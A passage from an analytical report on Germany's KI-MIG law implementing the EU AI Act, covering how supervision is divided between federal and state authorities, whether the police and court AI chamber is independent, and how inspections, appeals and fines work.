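Not every statement from the states supported a single supervisor. A statement from Hamburg on the draft law raised constitutional objections and called for the coordination centre to support state authorities in the new areas of Annex III as well, which assumes that those authorities would do some of the supervision.

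The dispute was about who should do the work and pay for it. The Bundesrat welcomed the government's attempt to implement the Act as leanly as possible and without adding national requirements.

### The government's reply

The federal government refused to transfer the product cases. It argued that nobody can judge the risk of an AI system separately from the product that contains it, so one authority should assess both. Companies would also keep dealing with the authority they already knew, as many of the affected industries had asked. The coordination centre would help authorities that did not yet have AI expertise.

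The argument about risk is convincing for a product like the lift, because the danger of its camera recognising a child too late depends on how the doors close, which lift inspectors understand. It is less convincing for the talking doll, where the difficult question is about psychological influence. The government still rejected the request on prohibitions too. It wanted each company to deal with one authority for all the bans, high-risk duties and transparency duties that apply to a product, and pointed out that the Commission's guidelines also favour examining them together.

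The shortage of specialists is the states' stronger argument. The government had made the same argument in the bill to explain why it did not want the data protection commissioner to supervise AI in policing and other sensitive areas. It said several authorities would compete for scarce AI experts and each build up its own expertise, which it called inefficient and uneconomical. The same problem arises with dozens of product authorities. The centre reduces it only if it has enough experts to lend.

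The government had also considered a single authority for all AI systems, possibly created by a treaty with the states. It rejected this mainly because the process would not have been finished before the EU's deadline. But that deadline had passed six months before the cabinet adopted the bill. Lack of time may explain why the government chose a quicker solution in 2026, but it is not a reason to reject a single authority later.

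The government maintained its constitutional objection to federal supervision of state bodies. It also refused to delay the states' new task by a year, because the Federal Network Agency would have been responsible in the meantime. It promised only to examine the proposals on the treaty clause and the tax software. Neither is in the enacted law, although the agency says that a state may delegate supervision of its public bodies to it.

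The government also rejected the proposal on banks. It saw no reason for BaFin to build up expertise in recruitment software and noted that Article 74(6) of the AI Act itself requires a direct connection with a financial service.

### The March hearing and the industry associations

The ten experts at the hearing on 23 March included the administrative law scholar Jonas Botta, the computer scientist Patrick Glauner and Lajla Fetic of the appliedAI Institute for Europe. The committee's report refers readers to the video recording for the experts' statements. The Greens later complained that the coalition's amendments did not adequately reflect the experts' advice.

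Some of the organisations represented at the hearing also gave their views in writing. The consumer federation vzbv, in *Verbraucher:innen bei KI-Aufsicht berücksichtigen!* (2026), called for AI supervision to take consumers into account. The German AI association, KI Bundesverband, was fairly content with the planned structure. In its *Stellungnahme Referentenentwurf* (2026), it welcomed the coordination centre as the first clear contact for companies, especially start-ups and smaller firms, but wanted changes to avoid bureaucracy and disadvantages for Germany as a business location.

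The digital economy association BVDW wanted a much stronger centre. Its *Position zur nationalen Durchführung der KI-Verordnung* (2026) warned that without a binding mechanism, the authorities would apply the Act differently, which would be hardest on small and growing companies. It proposed letting the centre make public decisions on general legal questions and requiring every supervisor to follow them. This would have solved the problem of the two police supervisors, but the government's constitutional objection would probably apply too.

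DIHK (2026), the umbrella organisation of the chambers of commerce, was more concerned with how the authorities would behave. It urged parliament to pass the law quickly and proposed a new paragraph requiring the authorities to use their discretion to promote innovation as far as possible. Section 2 does not include that paragraph.

The associations' positions therefore don't fully match those of the states or the government. Companies want uniform decisions, which favours a single supervisor, but according to the government many also want to keep the authority they already deal with. A software firm that sells to hospitals, banks and cities in several states has more to gain from a central AI authority than a company that makes only medical devices, which would gain little.

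### What the Bundestag changed in June

The Bundestag left the division of responsibilities largely unchanged but strengthened coordination. The centre's new recommendations on training and inspections can respond to technical developments and cover discrimination and other risks to fundamental rights. The committee described the recommendations as non-binding.

According to the SPD, the coalition added the federal-state committee in response to problems that authorities and companies found when they tested how the law would work in practice.

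Other changes make the structure easier to use. The committee suggested that the list of authorities on the Federal Network Agency's website include a chart showing who is responsible for what. The states can name a central contact for media cases, as the bill already allowed for their public bodies. The complaints system must be accessible and easy to use, a requirement the government had partly left to its explanatory notes.

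With the law, the Bundestag also adopted a resolution calling for further work toward a "one-stop shop", within the limits of the federal system. The government used the same term for its own model, in which a company deals with one familiar authority. The resolution's wording suggests that the Bundestag did not think the goal had been achieved. The Bundestag also asked the government to review regularly whether the agency's advice is efficient, effective and practical, using performance measures that the agency is to develop.

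### Posts and costs

In the bill, the government estimated how many new posts the federal authorities would need:

| Federal authority | New posts | Annual cost, including overheads |
|---|---|---|
| Federal Network Agency | 43 | 6.2 million euros |
| Federal Office for Information Security | 13 | 2.5 million euros |
| Central Office for Information Technology in the Security Sector | 8 | 1.5 million euros |
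| Federal Institute for Occupational Safety and Health | 5 | 1.0 million euros, from 2027 |
| Federal data protection commissioner | not stated | 1.0 million euros |

The Federal Network Agency would need a further 6.3 million euros a year, mainly for IT, the regulatory sandbox and a connection to the EU database, plus a one-time 3 million euros. About ten of its 43 posts are for general administration. BaFin is not in the table because it is funded separately, through levies on the companies it supervises.

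The 69 posts in the table are an estimate of what the authorities need, and the KI-MIG does not create or fund them. The government wrote in the bill that the ministries should cover the cost from their own parts of the federal budget, and left the details to future budget negotiations. The Bundestag's resolution also applies only within the available funds. The Greens had asked for enough posts at the agency, filled soon after the law entered into force, but the committee voted this down. Under Article 70(6) of the AI Act, the digital ministry has to report to the Commission on the authorities' money and staff, which should make it possible to compare the estimate with the actual number of posts.

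The states disputed the government's estimate of their costs. Besides the 33.1 million euros a year, the government expected them to spend only 28,000 euros once to set up the new supervision, an average of 1,750 euros per state, including its municipalities. The estimated one-time cost for the federal level is about 4 million euros.

The Bundesrat objected that 28,000 euros was unrealistic, because the states would have to adapt IT systems, hire staff and supervise their own public bodies, a task not included in earlier drafts. It also considered the annual figure unreliable. The government had surveyed the states in October 2025 and January 2026, with deadlines that the Bundesrat called too short for a valid estimate, and nobody yet knew how the supervision would work in practice.

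The government replied that it had no concrete evidence that the estimate was wrong, and the Bundesrat had offered no figure of its own. Even so, the one-off figure is hard to believe for a law that requires 16 states to organise AI supervision in their police forces, courts and town halls.

The states also wanted the federal government to pay. It refused, because under the constitution each level of government pays for its own tasks, and carrying out EU law is in principle a task for the states. The question of a single supervisor was therefore also about money, since the federal government would have had to pay for supervising the product cases if the Federal Network Agency had taken them over.

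### The evaluations in 2028 and 2029

Section 19 requires the government to review the structure twice and report to the Bundestag. The first evaluation is due by 29 January 2028, 18 months after the law entered into force. It covers how well the authorities have performed their tasks and worked together, and how the AI Act works in practice. Because the high-risk duties start so late, the authorities will have had little time to enforce them by then. The first evaluation can still show whether the states have named their authorities and whether complaints reach the right authority.

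The second is due by 29 July 2029 and covers whether the structure is effective, friendly to innovation and light on bureaucracy. The government must consider the views of companies, consumer groups, trade unions, employers and civil society, as well as the authorities' assessment of their money, technology and staff. It must also examine how well the authorities cooperate with the coordination centre.

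The government had rejected the Bundesrat's request that the centre study whether one authority could do the testing for all of them, because the centre is part of the structure under review. The government, which designed that structure, will evaluate it instead and must involve the Federal Network Agency, a representative selection of the other supervisors, and the data protection, cybersecurity and competition authorities. Section 19 does not require changes if the results are poor, so creating a single supervisor would take a new law and, for state bodies, probably a treaty or a constitutional amendment.

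## Whether supervision of police, border and court AI is independent

The most disputed part of the structure is the AI market surveillance chamber, which supervises high-risk AI in federal policing, border control and courts, and in elections. The AI Act requires supervisors in these areas to be more independent than in any other. Section 4 of the KI-MIG, which governs the chamber, meets several of the Act's conditions but appears to miss two, because the chamber has no budget of its own and German law does not specify what its members must know about data protection.

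### What Article 74(8) requires

Germany does not read the general duty of independence in Article 70(1) of the AI Act as ruling out ministerial oversight. The government's bill, printed by the Bundestag, says that part of the Federal Network Agency works under the substantive oversight of the digital ministry, and plans new posts there.

Ministerial oversight of the supervisor would be a bigger problem in policing, migration and the courts, because there the state itself uses the systems. The interior ministry is in charge of the Federal Police, so if a minister could tell the supervisor to leave its face recognition software alone, the government would be supervising itself.

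Article 74(8) therefore sets stricter conditions. A member state that does not appoint its data protection authorities must choose an authority that meets Articles 41 to 44 of Directive (EU) 2016/680, the EU's data protection law for police and criminal justice. For the chamber, this means the following:

| Condition in the directive | German rule | Met? |
|---|---|---|
| An independent public authority (Article 41) | A chamber inside the Federal Network Agency | Disputed |
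| No outside influence, no instructions (Article 42) | Section 4(3) guarantees both | On paper |
| Enough staff, money and equipment (Article 42) | The chamber can use the agency's | Depends on practice |
| Its own staff, whom it chooses and only its members direct (Article 42) | Agency staff, whom only the members direct while they work for the chamber | In part |
| A separate, public annual budget (Article 42) | None | No |
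| Transparent appointment by parliament, government, head of state or an independent body (Article 43) | The Federal President appoints the members to their posts at the agency | Yes |
| Qualifications, especially in data protection, laid down by law (Articles 43 and 44) | None specified | No |
| Dismissal only for serious misconduct or if a member no longer meets the conditions for the office (Article 43) | The agency's own statute applies | Not addressed in the government's reasons |
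| Legal rules on terms of at least four years, reappointment and incompatible work (Article 44) | The agency's own statute applies | Yes, according to the government |
| Professional secrecy (Article 44) | Article 78 of the AI Act already requires confidentiality | Yes |

Article 74(8) also prohibits market surveillance from affecting the independence of judges. If a federal court uses AI to research the law, the chamber can examine the software but cannot question the court's judgments.

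### The chamber's members, staff and money

The president of the Federal Network Agency chairs the chamber, and the agency's vice-presidents are the other two members. The government wanted senior people because of the rights at stake. The chamber decides by simple majority, so the vice-presidents can outvote the president. If one member is missing and the other two disagree, the president decides. The directive has no rules on voting, so none of this conflicts with it.

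Section 4(3) of the enacted text in the Bundesgesetzblatt follows the directive closely. The chamber acts "completely independently", is free from direct and indirect influence, and neither seeks nor accepts instructions. It is also responsible for each case from opening to final decision, so a ministry cannot block an investigation by preventing the agency's ordinary staff from opening one.

The members' other jobs make this guarantee weaker than it looks. The digital ministry may oversee the president's work on recruitment software, but no ministry may interfere when the president deals with the Federal Police's software. Although the law separates these roles, the president still depends on the government for the agency's budget and posts. The directive also covers indirect influence, though this dependence does not prove that anyone will influence the chamber.

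In a 2012 judgment on Austria's data protection commission, the European Court of Justice held that freedom from instructions was not enough for complete independence. The commission's members took no instructions, but its managing member was a federal official supervised by a superior, and its office was part of the Federal Chancellery. The court was interpreting an older directive, but the current one also uses the term "complete independence".

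The German chamber is better protected than the Austrian commission was in one respect. Its staff come from the agency, but only the chamber's members may direct them while they work for the chamber. Those members also run the agency, so they can presumably decide whom to assign. However, the law doesn't guarantee the chamber any permanent staff, and an official who works for it part of the time may return to a unit under ministerial oversight.

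The law more clearly fails to meet the directive's requirement for a separate public budget, which can be part of the overall state budget. Section 4 only lets the chamber use the agency's staff and equipment. So nobody outside the agency can tell from the budget how much money the supervision of police AI receives, or whether the government has cut it.

Rules on qualifications are also missing. Braun, Iglesias Keller and colleagues (2025), in *Stellungnahme zum Referentenentwurf eines Gesetzes zur Durchführung der Verordnung (EU) 2024/1689*, a statement from the Weizenbaum Institute for research on digital society, pointed out that the agency's statute did not require the expertise that the directive demands. They suggested as a model the requirements that the Federal Data Protection Act sets for the federal data protection commissioner. The law that introduced the KI-MIG also amended three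 other laws, but not the agency's statute.

The researchers worded their legal objections cautiously and welcomed the choice of an existing independent federal authority. Their objection that the chamber would not take part in European cooperation under the directive is weaker than the rest, because that cooperation concerns how countries apply data protection law to the police, which is not the chamber's job.

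They had complained that the 2025 draft did not explain what decisions the chamber could make. This criticism applies less to the final law, because section 11 of the KI-MIG expressly gives the chamber the same market surveillance powers as the other supervisors named in section 2.

Section 4(4) requires the chamber to report to the Bundestag every year. The government introduced this duty because a body that takes no instructions from ministers still needs some democratic control. The duty does not weaken the chamber's independence, since data protection authorities also report to parliaments. But the law does not specify what the report must contain, so the chamber could leave out how many staff it used or how many systems it examined.

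Parliament could easily repair both failings by giving the chamber its own line in the federal budget and writing qualifications into the agency's statute. It is harder to settle whether a chamber inside an agency can count as an authority. The government argues that the term "authority" is broad and that the chamber can qualify despite being part of a larger body, as long as nobody can supervise or instruct the chamber. Braun and colleagues doubt that the EU legislators had such an arrangement in mind.

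### Why the data protection authorities expected the task

In May 2024, before the AI Act was in force, the Datenschutzkonferenz (2024), the joint body of Germany's federal and state data protection authorities, argued that its members were the natural choice to supervise AI because they had the expertise, the required independence and established procedures for cooperating. They would also keep supervising any AI system that processed personal data, because the AI Act does not replace data protection law.

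In a press release a few days later, the Datenschutzkonferenz (2024) recommended the data protection authorities as market surveillance authorities for AI in general, not just in policing and the courts, with exceptions for sectors such as finance and critical infrastructure. It argued that only this solution would let companies get advice and supervision from a single source. The government later used almost the same argument for the Federal Network Agency.

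The digital ministry's draft of September 2025 gave supervision of these sensitive areas to the agency instead. The state data protection authorities responded in *Scharfe Kritik von Landesdatenschutzbehörden* (2025) that the AI Act had already assigned the task to them. Berlin's data protection commissioner, Meike Kamp, warned that the draft would massively weaken fundamental rights.

Article 74(8) expressly allows another authority, so the claim that the Act had already assigned the task to the data protection authorities goes too far. The Datenschutzkonferenz argued more carefully in its statement on the draft law. It acknowledged that Germany could choose another authority, but stressed that only one meeting the directive's conditions qualifies and that the article clearly links the task to data protection supervision. This argument is more convincing because the Act names the data protection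 authorities first and requires any alternative to meet the rules that apply to them.

Braun and colleagues also preferred the federal data protection commissioner, even if the chamber met all the conditions. They argued that the AI Act aims both to promote innovation and to protect fundamental rights, and that protecting rights matters more in policing, migration and the courts. A face recognition error can lead to an arrest, and an error in an asylum program can contribute to a deportation. Experience with product rules is less important in such cases than experience with the rights of the people affected.

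### The government's reply

The government gave three reasons for choosing the agency. First, it wanted clear responsibilities, so that companies and public bodies would not have to deal with different supervisors. Second, it wanted the AI Act interpreted uniformly, and feared that the data protection authorities would focus on fundamental rights and lacked experience with product regulation. Third, AI experts were scarce. All three reasons reflected its aim of implementing the Act in a way that promotes innovation and creates little bureaucracy.

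The ministry also considered making the whole agency independent or creating an independent department inside it. It chose a chamber because the agency already had decision-making chambers under other laws, and described this as the best balance between legal requirements and practicality. The Nationaler Normenkontrollrat (2026), the independent council that reviews the costs of German legislation, found that the ministry had examined alternatives and explained its decision comprehensibly. That finding is little evidence of whether the chamber meets the directive's conditions.

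The agency's experience with product regulation is an advantage, because the Act's high-risk duties follow the pattern of product law and a supervisor has to be able to check them. The federal data protection commissioner would have had to learn product regulation. But the agency has to learn about policing and data protection, and the directive makes knowledge of data protection a condition, while it doesn't require knowledge of product regulation.

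The argument for a single supervisor is weaker because the Federal Police will have two in any case. The chamber checks whether the police's face recognition software complies with the AI Act, and the data protection commissioner checks whether the police may process the pictures. The commissioner's written statement for the March hearing, BfDI (2026), focused particularly on how the two kinds of supervision interact. The government also expects the coordination to take work, and its cost estimate for the commissioner includes regular talks with the agency about who is responsible for what.

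The government also cannot stop the states from choosing their data protection authorities to supervise state police, so the different interpretations it worries about could arise even if the chamber worked perfectly.

### Which police, border and court AI the chamber cannot reach

The 2025 draft did not exclude state bodies from federal supervision. Braun and colleagues warned that this might violate the constitution, citing a 2003 ruling in which the Federal Constitutional Court held that federal and state administrations are separate in principle. *The AI Act in Germany*, a June 2026 policy brief by Monsees and Fuß, reports that several states and data protection authorities also resisted this. Monsees and Fuß call the resulting exception for state bodies a compromise that respects the constitution but risks fragmented supervision.

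The exception covers part of migration as well as most policing and most courts. The Federal Office for Migration and Refugees decides on asylum applications, but state and municipal immigration offices issue residence permits. If such an office uses AI to assess applicants, an authority chosen under state law supervises that use. A state can also take over some border policing by agreement with the federal government, so even border control is not entirely federal.

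The chamber may still influence state policing through the companies that supply the police. If section 2(6) covers only the state bodies, the chamber would supervise a private company that sells face recognition software to the Bavarian police. An order to correct the software would help people in Bavaria too, although the chamber could not check how the police there use it.

The states' supervisors must meet the same conditions of independence, but the KI-MIG does not repeat these conditions or specify who checks that they are met. If a state gave supervision to a department of its interior ministry, the federal government could not simply transfer it to the chamber. The European Commission could take action, but only against Germany as a whole.

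The intelligence services are outside the chamber's supervision for a different reason. The AI Act does not apply to systems used exclusively for national security, so no authority supervises those systems under the Act.

### Individual searches and secret data

Section 4(5) also limits what the chamber can examine when the federal bodies it does supervise use face recognition or other remote biometric identification, whether live or in existing recordings. The AI Act bans live identification in public places for law enforcement, with a few exceptions, such as searching for kidnapping victims or preventing a terrorist attack. In those cases, a court or an independent administrative authority normally has to authorise each use in advance. For searches of existing recordings, the police must generally obtain authorisation beforehand or within 48 hours.

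If the Federal Police uses a program to search recordings from a railway station for a suspect, the chamber can check whether the program has the required documentation, whether trained staff oversee it, and whether the police documented the search. It cannot decide whether the suspected crime justified the search or whether the judge should have approved it.

The government wants to prevent the chamber and the courts from reaching contradictory decisions about the same search, which is a sensible reason to leave the individual decision to a judge. But a judge sees one application at a time and may not notice that the police request such searches far more often than before. People who never learn that the police searched for their face are also unlikely to go to court. The chamber would be well placed to notice a pattern, because the AI Act gives market surveillance authorities access to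 the documentation, but it could not determine whether the individual searches were lawful.

The limit in section 4(5) applies only to the chamber, although the government's reasons refer to market surveillance authorities in general. An authority that supervises state police could therefore have a wider remit than the chamber. The data protection commissioner also keeps her own powers to examine how the Federal Police handles personal data.

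Section 11(5) bars supervisors from collecting data from public bodies if this would endanger confidential sources or classified information. They can make an exception in an individual case if they need the data for their work, but they must then take special security precautions. The government's example is a case where there is concrete evidence of a particularly serious breach. Such evidence will often be hard to find without first seeing the data. Section 11(5) also has no rule for who decides if the police and the chamber disagree.

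### No fines for public bodies

Section 17(2) exempts federal and state public bodies from all fines under the AI Act and the KI-MIG. If a private security company and the Federal Police use the same recruitment program unlawfully, the supervisor can fine only the company. Article 99(8) of the AI Act lets each member state decide how far fines apply to its public bodies. German data protection law has a similar exemption.

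A fine against the Federal Police would mostly move money within the federal budget, so the exemption from fines weakens deterrence less than it would for a company. But it still removes a way to mark a breach as serious. It also affects people who want to know why an AI system contributed to a decision about them, because only private deployers risk a fine of up to 50,000 euros for refusing the explanation the Act requires.

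Supervisors can still order public bodies to correct a breach or restrict their use of a system, but the government says they may not interfere with official decisions. If the asylum office used a faulty program to assess evidence, the chamber could act against the program, but asylum seekers would have to go to court to challenge the decisions in their cases.

Enforcing such an order may be difficult. The general federal law on administrative enforcement rules out coercive measures against public authorities unless another law allows them, and the KI-MIG does not appear to do so. If the Federal Police ignored an order, the chamber would probably have to rely on the interior ministry or on public pressure.

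The interior ministry would already know about the case from the hearing under section 9(3), which the chamber must hold for law enforcement authorities even in urgent cases. The Federal Data Protection Act has a similar rule for the data protection commissioner, but it lets the commissioner skip the hearing in urgent cases, including those involving law enforcement. If a face recognition program kept identifying innocent people as suspects, the chamber would still have to wait for the ministry's comment, although it could set a short deadline.

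The ministry can comment but has no veto, so this is compatible with the ban on instructions. Its comment should also explain what it has done about the problem, which can make an order from the chamber unnecessary. But the exception gives the police more warning than other authorities get, in the area where the AI Act demands the strictest supervision.

The government explained in the bill that it intended the hearing only for the superiors of federal bodies, because it did not want to interfere with the states' own procedures. But the wording of section 9(3) also covers state bodies, and the Bundestag did not correct it. State supervisors would be safer following the wording until someone clarifies it.

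### Who could settle the dispute

The Bundestag passed section 4 in June 2026 exactly as the government had proposed it, although the Left objected to the agency's leadership running the chamber and the Greens criticised its independence.

The European Commission can bring infringement proceedings if it believes that Germany has not met the conditions of Article 74(8). The question can also reach the European Court of Justice through a German court, for example if a company challenges an order from the chamber and argues that the chamber should not have the power to issue it. Such a case is more likely once the high-risk duties apply and the chamber has more to enforce.

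The chamber's first report to the Bundestag, covering 2026, is due by 31 March 2027. It will give members of parliament their first regular chance to ask how many people work for the chamber, what they cost and whether any ministry has tried to influence them.

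## Inspections, appeals and fines

Section 11 of the KI-MIG gives all German AI supervisors, from the Federal Network Agency to a state office that inspects lifts, the same basic powers. Most of these powers come from Regulation (EU) 2019/1020, the EU's general law on market surveillance, which mainly concerns physical products. Article 74(1) of the AI Act extends them to AI systems and to everyone who has duties under the Act. Supervisors can therefore also inspect a company that only uses an AI system.

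### What inspectors may do

Under Article 14 of Regulation 2019/1020, the authorities may:

- demand documents, technical specifications and data
- ask about the supply chain and how widely a product has spread
- carry out inspections without notice
- enter business premises, land and vehicles
- obtain samples, under a false name if necessary, and take them apart to see how they work
- order a company to end a breach or remove a risk
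- ban, withdraw or recall the product if the company does not act

The AI Act also gives authorities access to the data a provider used to train and test a high-risk system. They may demand the source code only if they need it to check the system against the high-risk requirements and other tests have not been enough.

Section 11(2) lets inspectors examine and sample AI systems remotely, since they cannot take a program that runs on a company's servers to a laboratory. They can do this, for example, through programming interfaces, which allow one program to send requests to another. The AI Act already permits remote checks "as appropriate", but the government said in the bill that it wanted to remove any doubt.

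The authorities may also bring in outside helpers, especially for technical work, but remain responsible for the decisions. Outside help could ease the shortage of AI experts that the states complained about, although many suitable experts probably work for the industry under inspection. Section 11 has no specific rule on such conflicts of interest.

A bank may have to pay for its own AI inspection, because the law that introduced the KI-MIG added these inspections, on site or remote, to the measures whose costs BaFin charges to the company concerned. These costs include outside helpers, according to the enacted text in the Bundesgesetzblatt.

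Inspectors may enter premises only during normal business hours, unless they have to prevent an urgent danger to public safety and order. They do not need a court order for an ordinary inspection, but the constitution generally requires one for searching an office for hidden evidence, which is a greater intrusion.

The AI Office has similar powers over the systems reserved for it. Its inspectors may also seal business premises and records. According to the amending regulation on EUR-Lex, if national law requires a court order for the inspection, the judge may check whether the planned coercion is arbitrary or excessive, but not whether the inspection is necessary.

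Under Section 11(6), if a supervisor explains why it needs data protected by tax secrecy, tax authorities must hand them over without delay.

### One case from complaint to order

In the nurse's case, the Federal Network Agency has to examine her claim that the Munich firm's recruitment program is itself faulty.

The high-risk duties apply to recruitment software from 2 December 2027. CMS's *Guide on AI Omnibus* (2026), a law firm's guide promoted by Microsoft, points out that they do not apply to a system that was lawfully on the market before then and whose design has not changed. If the Munich firm released a redesigned version in early 2028, the duties would apply to it.

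The agency starts by demanding the technical documentation, the test results and the logs. It also buys access to the program under another name. It submits thousands of pairs of invented applications through the programming interface, with each pair differing only in the applicant's age. A university institute helps analyse the results, which show that the program consistently ranks older applicants lower.

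The firm's documents do not explain why, so inspectors visit its office unannounced. They find that the training data came mostly from companies that hired young staff, and that nobody had checked the data for this bias. The AI Act requires such checks. The agency now has enough evidence and does not need the source code.

The agency must normally give the firm at least ten working days to comment before it issues an order. It can then require the firm to correct the program or take it off the market. Under Article 79 of the AI Act, the firm has at most 15 working days to comply. This may be too short to retrain and test a model, so the firm might have to suspend sales even if it is willing to cooperate.

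If the firm does nothing, the agency can ban the program from the German market. Because the firm also sells it in Austria, the agency informs the Commission and the other member states. If none of them objects within three months, the ban counts as justified, and the other countries must restrict the program too. For prohibited AI practices, the period is 30 days.

### When an appeal suspends an order

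The Munich firm can challenge the order by filing an objection with the authority and, if that fails, by suing in an administrative court. Under the general rule in German law, either step suspends the order, so the firm could keep selling the program during the dispute, which can take years.

The Federal Network Agency can prevent a legal challenge from suspending its order by declaring the order immediately enforceable, if it gives written reasons why the public interest requires this. The firm can then ask a court to restore the suspension. The court's ruling on this urgent request may matter more than the final judgment, because customers are unlikely to wait several years for recruitment software.

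Section 11(7) reverses the general rule in three areas. An appeal does not suspend an order that concerns:

- AI in radio equipment covered by section 36(1) of the German radio equipment law
- AI in medical devices covered by section 45(5) of the German law on medical devices
- an AI system that BaFin supervises

Appeals do not suspend orders about AI in radio equipment and medical devices, because the government wanted the procedure to match product law, where appeals do not suspend orders either. Otherwise, a manufacturer could have delayed an order about a device's AI by appealing, but not an order about the device itself. An appeal does suspend an order about the camera in a lift, because appeals also suspend orders under the product law for lifts.

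The government argued that BaFin's orders should be immediately enforceable because public trust in the financial system requires quick action. Most BaFin orders under financial law are immediately enforceable too. The KI-MIG rule also covers the coercive measures BaFin uses to enforce an order, such as penalty payments.

The effect of an appeal depends on which authority issued the order, and the result can still look odd. A bank that BaFin orders to stop using a credit score must obey during its appeal. But if the Federal Network Agency orders the credit bureau to correct the same score, the bureau's appeal suspends the order unless the agency has declared it immediately enforceable. Small insurers supervised by a German state also have an advantage over large ones when they appeal, because section 11(7) mentions only BaFin.

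### The AI Act's ceilings

A supervisor can fine a company as well as order it to correct a breach. The fine is optional because German authorities have discretion over whether to pursue administrative offences.

Article 99 of the AI Act sets ceilings for the most important breaches. Each consists of a fixed amount and a percentage of the company's worldwide turnover in the previous financial year. For most companies, the higher of the two applies:

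- 35 million euros or 7 percent for using a banned AI practice
- 15 million euros or 3 percent for breaching the main duties of providers, deployers, importers, distributors and certification bodies, including the transparency duties
- 7.5 million euros or 1 percent for giving authorities or certification bodies incorrect, incomplete or misleading information in reply to a request

For a group with 2 billion euros in turnover, the maximum fine is 140 million euros (7 percent) for a banned practice, 60 million (3 percent) for a breach of the main duties, and 20 million (1 percent) for misleading information. The percentage sets the maximum in all three cases because it is higher than the fixed amount, which is 35 million euros for a banned practice.

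The lower amount applies to small and medium-sized enterprises (SMEs), which have fewer than 250 employees and either up to 50 million euros in turnover or up to 43 million in total assets. If the Munich firm has a turnover of 5 million euros, it can be fined at most 350,000 euros for a banned practice, 150,000 for a breach of the main duties and 50,000 for misleading information. A small subsidiary of a large group usually does not qualify, because the EU definition also counts the staff and finances of linked companies.

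The Digital Omnibus partly extended the rule to a new category of somewhat larger companies, called small mid-caps. *What European startups and SMEs should know* (2026), a page by the industry association ACT, describes them as companies with fewer than 750 employees and under 150 million euros in turnover. The law firm alert *Digital omnibus on AI* reports that the final text sets a separate cap for each of the two size categories. According to Lawwwing, a compliance company, the lower amount does not apply to banned practices, so small mid-caps still face the higher amount for those.

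| Maximum fine | Group, 2 billion euros in turnover | Small mid-cap, 120 million | SME, 5 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banned practice | 140 million euros | 35 million euros | 350,000 euros |
| Breach of the main duties | 60 million euros | 3.6 million euros | 150,000 euros |
| Misleading information | 20 million euros | 1.2 million euros | 50,000 euros |

The amendment makes the biggest difference for breaches of the main duties, where the ceiling for a small mid-cap would otherwise have been 15 million euros. It also means that the maximum fine for such a breach jumps from about 4.5 million euros for a company just below 150 million euros in turnover to 15 million for one that has outgrown the category.

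These are maximum amounts. When setting a fine, the authority must consider how serious the breach was, how long it lasted, how many people it affected and whether the company acted deliberately. It must also consider what the company did to limit the damage, how well it cooperated, and whether another authority has already fined it for the same conduct. If the Munich firm had found the bias itself and stopped selling the program, it could expect a much lower fine than if it had hidden the test results.

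Most of these fines cannot be imposed yet, because the high-risk duties do not apply until December 2027 for Annex III systems and August 2028 for regulated products. The transparency duties have applied since 2 August 2026. Since 2 December, the bans have also covered AI systems that create sexual images of people without their consent or depictions of child sexual abuse. A grace period also ended that day for older image and text generators, whose providers must now mark their output in a machine-readable way, according to CMS.

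### The German fines of up to 50,000 euros

Section 15 of the KI-MIG fills the gaps that Article 99 leaves. It refers to the 2024 version of the Act and sets a maximum of 50,000 euros for breaches in four areas:

- Providers must give authorities the information and documents they request about a high-risk system, and access to its logs.
- Some deployers must assess how a high-risk system could affect fundamental rights, keep the assessment up to date and report the result to the authority.
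- Certification bodies must report certain facts to their notifying authority and to each other, such as certificates they have refused or withdrawn.
- Deployers must give people an explanation when a high-risk system contributed to a decision that significantly affects them. The German fine covers biometrics, education, employment and essential services.

Because public bodies are exempt from fines, the penalty for a missing fundamental rights assessment mainly affects banks that use AI for credit scoring, life and health insurers that use it to set prices, and private companies that provide public services. A fine of 50,000 euros would hardly deter a large bank. An order from BaFin to stop using the system until the assessment is complete would have a greater effect.

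Germany's ordinary rules on administrative offences further limit these fines. If a breach was negligent rather than deliberate, the maximum is halved to 25,000 euros. A company that fails to give an explanation can be fined only if the failure was deliberate. This is because German law punishes negligence only where the statute says so, and section 15 mentions it for the other offences but not for this one. If a private hospital forgot to answer the nurse's request, the authority could order it to reply but could not fine it.

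However, a fine should exceed the profit a company made from its breach, and the authority may go above the legal maximum of 50,000 euros to achieve this.

The fines for uncooperative companies are inconsistent. A group with 2 billion euros in turnover risks a fine of up to 20 million euros if it sends the Federal Network Agency misleading documents, but only 50,000 euros under section 15 if it sends none. Providers of high-risk systems can face a larger fine for refusing, because they must also show on request that their systems comply with the Act. Breaching that duty carries a fine of up to 15 million euros or 3 percent of turnover.

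For very small firms, unlike larger ones, the maximum fine is lower for sending misleading information than for sending nothing. A firm with a turnover of 2 million euros faces a fine of up to 20,000 euros for misleading information, compared with 50,000 euros for sending nothing. Section 15 has no special rule for small companies.

The AI Office can punish the same refusal much more severely. For the systems it supervises, the Digital Omnibus applies the ceiling of 15 million euros or 3 percent to breaches of any applicable duty, including those that Article 99 does not list. The AI Office can also impose daily penalty payments of up to 5 percent of average daily turnover until the company complies, which would be about 274,000 euros a day for the group. The KI-MIG sets no amount for penalty payments, so the Federal Network Agency is bound by the general federal limit of 25,000 euros per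 payment, although it can impose payments repeatedly.

### How the authorities impose a fine

Section 17(1) lets each market surveillance authority impose fines in its own area. The notifying authorities and the bodies that assess certification companies can also impose fines. The wording leaves a small gap for biometrics, where it refers to the permanent notifying authority that Germany has yet to name, but not to the Federal Office for Information Security, which fills the role for now. One could argue that the power to fine comes with the role, but the law does not settle this.

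The government does not seem to expect many fine proceedings. It estimated in the bill that they would take the Federal Network Agency about 2,660 working hours a year, less than two full-time posts. A single dispute with a large company could take up much of that time.

Section 16 adapts the German law on administrative offences, which also covers parking tickets, to the much larger fines in Article 99 of the AI Act. Most of that law applies, but section 16 excludes two of its provisions.

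Section 17 of that law contains the general rules on the size of fines, including the lower maximum for negligence. The AI Act has its own ceilings and treats negligence only as one factor in setting the fine, so the German rule would have weakened the Act. Deliberate and negligent breaches are both punishable, under the same ceiling.

Section 30(1) and (2) of the same law is more important for companies. Under these provisions, a German authority can normally fine a company only if someone in a leading position has committed an offence. This would be hard to prove in the recruitment case, because the data team chose the training data, the product team tested the program and the managing director approved its release without knowing about the bias. Section 16 excludes these provisions, so the Federal Network Agency can fine the firm directly without having to show which manager was responsible.

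In 2019, Berlin's data protection authority fined the housing company Deutsche Wohnen more than 14 million euros, but a Berlin court stopped the case, partly because the decision did not identify an offence by a manager. In 2023, the European Court of Justice held that data protection authorities can fine a company without attributing the breach to an identified person, as long as the company acted deliberately or negligently. The KI-MIG avoids the same dispute for the large AI fines. For the German fines of up to 50,000 euros, the authority still has to find an offence by someone in a leading position, which may include a failure to supervise staff properly.

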